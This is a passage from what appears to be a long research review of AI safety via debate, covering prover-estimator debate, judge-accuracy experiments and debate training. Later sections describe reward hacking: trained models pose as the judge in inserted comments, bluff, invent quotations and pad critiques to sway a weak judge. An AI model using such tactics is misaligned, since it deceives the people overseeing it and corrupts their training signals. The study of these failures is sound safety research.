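The whole argument must therefore be short enough to write out and consist of steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the same research, explains why this is a serious restriction. An AI system may solve a problem quickly using shortcuts learned from an enormous amount of data, while a solution people can follow takes far longer. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000, so that writing everything out takes a million steps. If Bob picks one of the first 1,000 steps and Alice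 justifies only that one, she writes 2,000. But then Alice can obfuscate again, because Bob may not know which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two players different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes the argument and decides which part to examine. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the claims are to be true, so he no longer has to find the error.

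1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the more probable Bob considers her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A program works out what these new probabilities imply for the original claim, and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. If Alice named the right direction, she gains an amount proportional to the difference on average. If she named the wrong one, she loses that amount, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.
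5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the claim for the next round, which is played for higher stakes.
6. After the last round, a person judges the claim that is left, and the players settle up in the same way according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with four subclaims. Exactly one of them is false, and neither player knows which. In the older versions of debate, Bob had to pick the false one and would have been right one time in four. Now he says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 75% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She can then pick a subclaim and say that 75% is too low or too high for it. If the person judges that subclaim next, and the stake is 1, she can expect the following:

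| Alice's subclaim is | Chance | She said "too low" | She said "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3/4 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| False | 1/4 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Alice can profit only if she knows something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities don't reflect. If she has hidden the error so well that she can't find it either, she has no such knowledge. The rules therefore rely on Bob knowing what Alice knows. Irving confirmed this in the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, and said that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob.

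Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice could use, Bob has a reply that keeps her gains from his errors very small and doesn't need vastly more computing power than hers. The limit on his computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims but about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small. The proof shows only that a good reply exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

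### When every step has to be right

Bob can also use probabilities dishonestly. In the bridge example, the bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound. All ten are, and Alice knows it. Bob says that exactly one bolt is loose and that he can't tell which, so each has a 90% chance of being sound. He is completely wrong about the bridge but only ten percentage points off on any bolt, so his penalty is small when Alice picks one and the judge checks it.

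Honest arguments therefore have to be *stable*. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, an argument is ρ-stable when

P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

In the bridge example, an error probability of 0.1 per bolt is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ is 10. If the developers set up the game for arguments with a ρ of at most 4, the bridge argument violates the condition, and Alice is not guaranteed a reward for telling the truth. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000 if Alice presents all the steps at once.

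By contrast, suppose Alice argues that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. To overturn the majority, Bob would have to cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he has to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

Developers could allow a larger ρ, but honesty would then have a smaller advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, this is about 1,000 for a ρ of 4 and 100,000 for a ρ of 10. (The definition of stability given here dates from July 2026, when they corrected an error in their main theorem.)

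If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, she loses, just as she would if the claim were false. Barnes admired the mathematics but said that it doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The difficulty was always to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both is an easy way to be safe. This seems right, and Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they haven't shown whether most questions have stable arguments. They suggest building such arguments from independent pieces of evidence, but then the judge has to know that the evidence is independent, which was the difficulty with Eve's three references. For mathematical subclaims, where every step usually matters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

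### Admitting that a question is too hard

Irving and colleagues use a board game to show how a player could justify answering that nobody can know. Suppose the question is who wins with perfect play, and a debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says the game takes too long to settle within that limit. The players then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If he doesn't, Alice has justified her answer. Irving and colleagues would accept that answer, writing that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

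*AI safety via debate* also raises the problem of balancing admissions of ignorance against confident answers. Developers would notice if players admitted ignorance constantly, but they might not notice if a player confidently gave an answer that the evidence didn't support and the opponent couldn't convince the judge that it was unsupported.

In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob can't honestly say that nobody knows the answer, because both players know the number isn't prime. He can only say that he knows Alice's argument is wrong but can't show where, and a liar could say the same about a sound argument.

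If the judge gives neither side the win in such a case, the debate is a draw, and Barnes and colleagues worried that liars would aim for this. Unlike a draw in Go, where both players have the same score, this draw means only that the debate ended before anyone settled the question, so it isn't evidence that the two answers are equally likely. It also differs from the ties that Irving and Askell expect between strong players, which happen because both give the true answer. Scoring an unresolved debate as 0 would still affect training, because a liar who would otherwise get −1 does better by causing confusion, and the honest player gets 0 instead of +1.

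Prover–estimator debate avoids draws by making Alice responsible for showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong. It also gives developers a warning sign that doesn't require knowing any correct answers. They can calculate in advance the average reward that an honest Alice with stable arguments should get against a strong Bob. If she gets clearly less, they shouldn't rely on her answers. But the average covers many questions, so they can't use it to identify which of her answers are wrong.

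## How often do judges pick the right side?

Nobody can work out from theory how often real judges will fall for a lie, so researchers have measured it. They take questions whose answers they know, have two debaters argue for different answers, and count how often the judge picks the correct one. The debaters in the digit experiment used pixels as their arguments, but those in the experiments below use words and haven't been trained to win verdicts.

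### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. The debaters can read the whole text, while the judge can read only part of it or none. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns. Carro and colleagues report that these debates did not make judges more accurate.

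Longer debates between skilled people worked better for Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns debating and judging. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked real quotes as real. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. At the end the judge scored

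log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, a judge who ends up 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so it pays to state honest probabilities.

The comparison condition was *consultancy*, which has since become the usual baseline for debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct, while the judge asks questions. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

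Judges also erred for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest player had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less often with better debaters. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which should happen more often with better consultants. But Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

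A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a large difference using GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the one it expected to persuade the judge. The judges were either language models or people from a group of 21 who had passed a trial period. The table shows how often they chose the correct answer from two options.

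| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate improved the model judge's accuracy by more than half as much as reading the story would have.

Khan and colleagues also compared 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness, which they produced by changing the model and how it chose among drafts. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasive skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate.

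Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. This doesn't support Irving's later view that keeping the judge silent is a mistake. However, Irving was worried about judges who misunderstand the question, and a judge who only hasn't read the story may not need to ask much.

### What beating consultancy means

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a person hears from a single system that may be wrong, and if the person can't tell true answers from false ones, the system can succeed by sounding right. Suppose the judge believes a consultant with probability a if the consultant is right and b if the consultant is wrong. Since each case comes up half the time, the judge's accuracy is

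½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2.

If a consultant is so persuasive that the judge always agrees, accuracy is 50%, because consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge was 54% accurate, so it believed consultants arguing for the right answer only eight percentage points more often than those arguing for the wrong one.

Human judges may also struggle to pick the right side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about physics, probability and logic with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

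Beating consultancy is therefore easy if the consultants are good at persuading. Developers also aren't choosing between debate and consultancy, because a real assistant is usually right more than half the time and nobody makes it defend answers it considers false. The judge's unaided accuracy is a more informative comparison, since a method that can't beat it is useless as a source of scores.

### Missing information or missing ability?

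Researchers want to know whether people can supervise systems far more capable than they are. A convenient way to imitate that gap is to hide a story from the judge and let the debaters read it. The debaters then know something the judge can't work out, and the researchers can still look up the answer. Researchers can also easily confirm that the judge doesn't know the answer at the start. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's initial probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

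But a judge who hasn't read a story understands a passage from it once she sees it, while a judge who lacks ability can read an entire proof and still miss the mistake. The stories also came with an unusually good final check, because the software guaranteed that quotes were real. Khan and colleagues point out that without this guarantee, a liar could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

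Some of the benefit of those debates may therefore come from finding the relevant passages rather than from testing arguments. Judges who can see the text gain less from debate, which also supports this explanation.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped little compared with leaving the judge unaided, and sometimes lowered accuracy, when nothing was hidden from the judge and the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model.

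### People and models judging the same debates

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues relied on the judges' lack of expertise instead of hiding information from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded exploratory research on them and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, so each judge's first choice served as their unaided opinion.

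People in the debate group went from 41.3% right (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92), a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). People who talked to a consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. With a group this small, the debate group's final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may be little better than guessing. The debate group also started below the average for the whole experiment, 48.5%, so some of its improvement may just be a return to that average.

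The table shows the results for language models judging the same kind of debate, without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
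| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

These models were weaker than the debaters, but most already knew the facts. Even after losing six points, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than people were after a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why people gained and most of the models didn't. It doesn't explain why Gemma, the smallest model in the table, did no better than chance after the debate despite knowing a fair amount beforehand.

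Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, as in their jury tests. It was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4% to 20%. But the instructions asked the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so a judge that kept the false belief may have been obeying the first part rather than failing to follow the argument.

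### Do panels of judges help?

Human judges in the study were most accurate when Carro and colleagues combined their individual judgements by voting. These group decisions were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the vote. The judges in these votes were individually right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so simple voting added only about one point and weighted voting about four. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

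Discussion could make language-model judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven judges based on different models, who did not have to agree, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing the debate, while seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. These panels started close to 50% because they contained nearly equal numbers of judges with implanted beliefs favoring each side.

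Shared mistakes may explain the difference between the two kinds of seven-judge panel, as in the example of the 20 final checks. There were too few human groups to show how much people's mistakes overlap.

### A critic who is free to agree

Developers who want to use verdicts as rewards need to know whether a judge separates good answers from bad ones better after a debate than after only reading the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems, where a correct solution passes hidden tests, and on the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where it matches a hidden grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

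In this version of debate, one copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer, now called the consultant, defends its solution without a critic. In answer-only review, the judge sees only the solution. The consultant defends its own solution because assigning it one, as earlier studies did, made consultancy artificially weak.

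Elasky and colleagues measured the verdicts by *macro-F1*, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The F1 score for each class is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of answers the judge puts in the class that belong there, and recall, the share of answers belonging in the class that the judge puts there. If 70% of answers are correct and the judge approves every answer, it is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it has caught no incorrect answers.

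The table gives the gain in macro-F1, in hundredths.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debate over consultancy | Critic's first statement over answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
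| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and the others are not. In the successful pairs, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them. The models in these pairs could differ widely in ability. Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

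Pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had almost no such advantage, even though it was much better than the judge at solving problems. The judges in those pairs also stopped checking for themselves. Among the cases it judged correctly, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the solution in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

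Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy when the judge was stronger. When Qwen3.5-122B judged debates between copies of itself, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 for consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 for debate. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt halved debate's advantage, again by improving consultancy.

The debate scores stayed almost the same because the judge mostly repeated the critic's opinion. In the successful pairs, the verdicts after a debate scored within 0.03 of the critic's own decision to agree or disagree. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and the later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

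This is good evidence that a weak judge can use an honest critic, but much weaker evidence for debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. The proposer and critic could both win or both lose, so the game wasn't zero-sum, and neither had to defend something it thought was false. A judge who adopts the critic's opinion does well here but would do badly against a critic who was trying to mislead.

### Experts who disagree

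In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weak judges a harder task. They had pairs of strong models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, saw the full question. In the debates, each strong model had to defend its first answer for five turns.

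On average, judges were right 49.2% of the time after a debate. They were right 57.0% of the time after reading two experts who had argued without answering each other. Unaided judges were right 19.6% of the time, but that isn't a fair baseline, because they had to choose among all the listed answers. Guessing between the experts' two answers would have been right half the time, so the debates gave these judges essentially no help beyond narrowing the choice to two.

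After debates, judges did worse than average on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three question sets. They were right in only 33–44% of cases, depending on the judge and the experts, compared with 51–58% after separate arguments. In some of the cases they got wrong, judges may have given an answer that neither expert had proposed. But if the other errors occurred because the wrong expert was usually more convincing, they are systematic, and a majority vote would make them more common.

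Jiang and colleagues propose letting the experts look for the point on which they disagree and change their minds. Accuracy then rose to 62.1%. The judge contributed little to this result, since the experts agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Always following the better expert of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, but identifying that expert would have required an answer key. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to be right, and say that dishonest experts would be a problem for both their method and debate.

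With the weakest judges, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points on average, but with two stronger groups of judges, debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Elasky and colleagues' results show that a judge can also be too strong to need a debate's help. Together with Kenton and colleagues' results, this suggests that the verdict after a debate is more accurate than the judge's own opinion in a middle range of judge strength, where the judge can check an objection but would not have thought of it. That range may differ between people and models, and nobody has measured it for either.

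### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to relate success to the gap in strength more systematically in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat supervision as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and give each model an Elo rating for each role. As with Go programs, equal ratings mean an even chance of winning. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

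In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by picking the correct side. Engels and colleagues compared each model's rating in this game with its general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. They expected the curve to be flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once the model plays as well as anyone can.

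On three of four sets of questions, models with higher general ratings were better judges, while stronger debaters were neither easier nor harder to judge. On the fourth set, strength made little difference in either role. The result for judges is encouraging, but the result for debaters doesn't match Khan and colleagues' finding that better debaters make judges more accurate. However, Khan and colleagues ranked debaters by how often they persuaded judges, not by general strength.

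Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate what happens when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Three steps that each work 80% of the time all work only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimate a success rate of 51.7% for debate. Their other games came out much lower:

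- 13.5% for Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy;
- 10.0% for finding backdoors in code;
- 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape.

Debate scores higher than the other games mostly because of its rules. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% is very close to what a judge would score by guessing. It is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Each set contained just 20 questions, and Arena ratings partly measure what people like rather than what models can do.

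### Checking the judges against an answer key

All these percentages depend on someone knowing the right answers. People with unlimited time to read had answered the QuALITY questions, hidden tests determined which programming solutions were correct, and Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources such as NASA. These reference answers can also be wrong. While reading debates about another set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that some official tests didn't match the instructions, and they built a corrected version of the set.

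They recommend auditing debate before using it as a source of rewards, by checking whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. Developers can do the second check by reading the judge's reasoning. The first requires answers already known to be right or wrong, ideally to the same kind of question the system will face. For questions like the one about Eve, developers would have to run the audit on other questions and hope the result carries over.

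Some measurements can be made without an answer key. Khan and colleagues could rank debaters by persuasiveness from verdicts alone, but they needed the correct answers to show that persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. A judge's confidence can also be recorded for any question. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, people were at least 75% confident in 65% of cases, and they were right in 94% of those. Confidence was less informative in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where people rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 in only 28% of judgements and were right in 75% of those. Developers couldn't have told from the confidence ratings alone how often confident judges were right.

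People also find it hard to learn whom to trust without being told the answers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, each person had five conversations with the same AI advisor. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up following a consistently correct advisor 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without the answers, they followed the correct advisor 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every debate, so those judges could learn from their mistakes in a way that someone deciding about Eve can't.

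## What happens when models are trained to win the verdict?

Nobody had trained the debaters in those experiments to win verdicts, but the 2018 proposal depends on such training. This training is a harder test for the judge because it changes which arguments the judge sees. A judge may be right about nearly all the arguments models normally produce and still fall for an unusual one. Training makes winning arguments more common, including that one. Go doesn't have this problem because nothing a player says can change the count.

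Suppose a model answers mathematics questions, and a judge approves or rejects each answer. The judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, except that it always approves wrong answers that open with "An expert has checked this solution". At first, 60% of all answers are correct and 0.1% are wrong answers with that opening. The judge starts out right about 86% of the time, and a test on ordinary answers would hardly ever reveal its weakness. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its chance of approval, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

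| Rounds of training | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 60 | 95% | 52% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 2% |

Training first removes the ordinary mistakes. But answers with the false sentence win slightly more often than correct ones, so they eventually replace the correct ones. This is reward hacking, and developers who saw only the approval rate would think training was going well throughout.

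Debate is supposed to prevent this, because an opponent can tell the judge that no expert has checked the solution. If that brings the approval rate for such answers below 90%, training eliminates them. But the opponent also learns from verdicts, and may find a sentence that makes the judge reject correct answers.

### Learning to argue about hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic reported an early attempt at debate training. Debaters based on its Claude 2 model argued about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, and its main reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers. While the debaters trained, the judge learned from the correct answers.

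Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so they mainly show that the judge improved by training with an answer key. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make its verdicts more accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They had first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, to predict human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although half the consultants were defending wrong answers. The debater, a much smaller model called Llama 3 8B, first learned to imitate transcripts of earlier debates and then learned from debates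 against copies of itself.

At each of the debater's turns, the program generated two alternative speeches and played out the debate from each. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end. Training pushed the model to prefer the higher-scoring speech. The target probability for that preference came from the same curve that RLHF reward models use, but with the difference in scores multiplied by seven. If one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target was about 80%. The model went through two rounds of this training, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches about 1,252 questions.

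The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate when the debaters were fully trained (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant. After training, the judge sided with it 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's verdicts on consultants became no more accurate.

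To find out why debate did better, the researchers compared it with two stronger versions of consultancy. The accuracies below are averages over all of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Two debaters who see each other's first speeches | 77% |

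Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from having arguments for both answers. Only the debaters could reply to each other, which added two points at most. One-turn debates, which allowed no replies, produced verdicts as accurate as two-turn debates. The proposal's central mechanism, one player exposing the other's lie, therefore contributed little to these results.

The debaters learned more useful habits than the consultants. By the end of training they quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and mostly repeated their first quotations in their second speech. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' success with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with the training judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Some of what the consultants learned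 seems to have worked only on the judge they trained against.

### What a hacked judge looks like

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, reports the most direct test of whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. It compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's verdict is the reward and there is no opponent.

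Alice, a model roughly comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a competition-style mathematics problem. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed during training. It decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Training updates the shared model in both roles. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third kind of training, which rewarded matching the correct answer.

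In ordinary RLAIF, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems rose and then fell. Alice had started to insert comments into her solutions posing as the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did at 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

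With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy | What happens after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without an opponent | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays level |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy stays roughly level |

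Debate closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on the correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small, and it comes from three runs without an opponent, four with one and a single run with correct answers. Keeping accuracy level after the peak matters more in practice, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and wouldn't know when to stop training.

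The researchers also tracked how well the verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge approves, TN the incorrect answers it rejects, FP the incorrect answers it approves, and FN the correct answers it rejects. A judge that approves 90 of 100 correct answers and 20 of 100 incorrect ones has a coefficient of 0.70. If training teaches the model to win approval for 99 of the correct answers and 80 of the incorrect ones, the coefficient falls to 0.31. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without an opponent and remained stable for much longer with one.

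Slower learning could explain part of this delay. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its value in ordinary RLAIF. Only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. After the same number of steps, debate had therefore put less pressure on Alice to find the judge's weaknesses. But slower learning wouldn't by itself explain why her accuracy peaked higher.

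*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports an experiment on how exploits spread, in which models were trained on only a fifth of the problems. The model that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The models that learned from verdicts had a smaller gap in rewards. The researchers suggest that a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could change how a model answers all the others.

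Simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and did not stop the decline.

### When the critic does the hacking

Bob's word limit was essential. Without one, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. The blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

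Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely later, because he earned points only when the judge ruled against Alice. He found real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problems.

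The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mainly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge easily believed him. When Alice could reply to the critique, her accuracy rose nearly to its level with the normal judge and no reply, but her replies became full of capital letters and accusations.

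Alice's solutions improved even while Bob was lying about them. This can happen if his lies make the judge less accurate but leave correct answers more likely to win than incorrect ones. Suppose the judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and Bob's accusations reduce those rates to 50% and 10%. If half of Alice's answers are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. But a correct answer is five times as likely to win as an incorrect one, so Alice still has a reason to solve the problem. Training would go wrong if the accusations worked better against correct answers than against incorrect ones, for example because a correct answer looked strange.

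*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Wells and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar outcome. Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge, and compared debate with training without an opponent and training on the correct answers. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the reward hacking worsened as training continued. Carro and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that debate is promising for training, but still call judge exploitation an open challenge.

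In another experiment, the DeepMind researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes giving herself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With more training she learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. When using the weakened judge, the researchers also told Bob to mislead the judge. He kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, but Alice's peak accuracy was again about the same. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that an instruction is a mild form of misalignment. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop so easily.

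The DeepMind researchers mostly don't mind if Bob lies. After training they keep only Alice's first answer, so they want Bob to attack it as hard as he can, regardless of its merits. That is a reasonable defence of debate as a way to get correct solutions, but it's less convincing as a defence of debate as a way to get honest models. Alice and Bob are one network, so every lie that wins for Bob changes the network that also writes Alice's answers. The researchers themselves worry about reward hacking because a model rewarded for small deceptions may learn to deceive more generally. They haven't yet tested whether debate training makes the model more or less deceptive outside the debate.

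### Does the critic have to learn?

If a critic that never trains worked as well as Bob, developers could avoid most of his tricks. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without updating any model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, score the results. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 solutions imitates the effect of training Alice, and choosing the most damaging of 10 critiques imitates the effect of training Bob.

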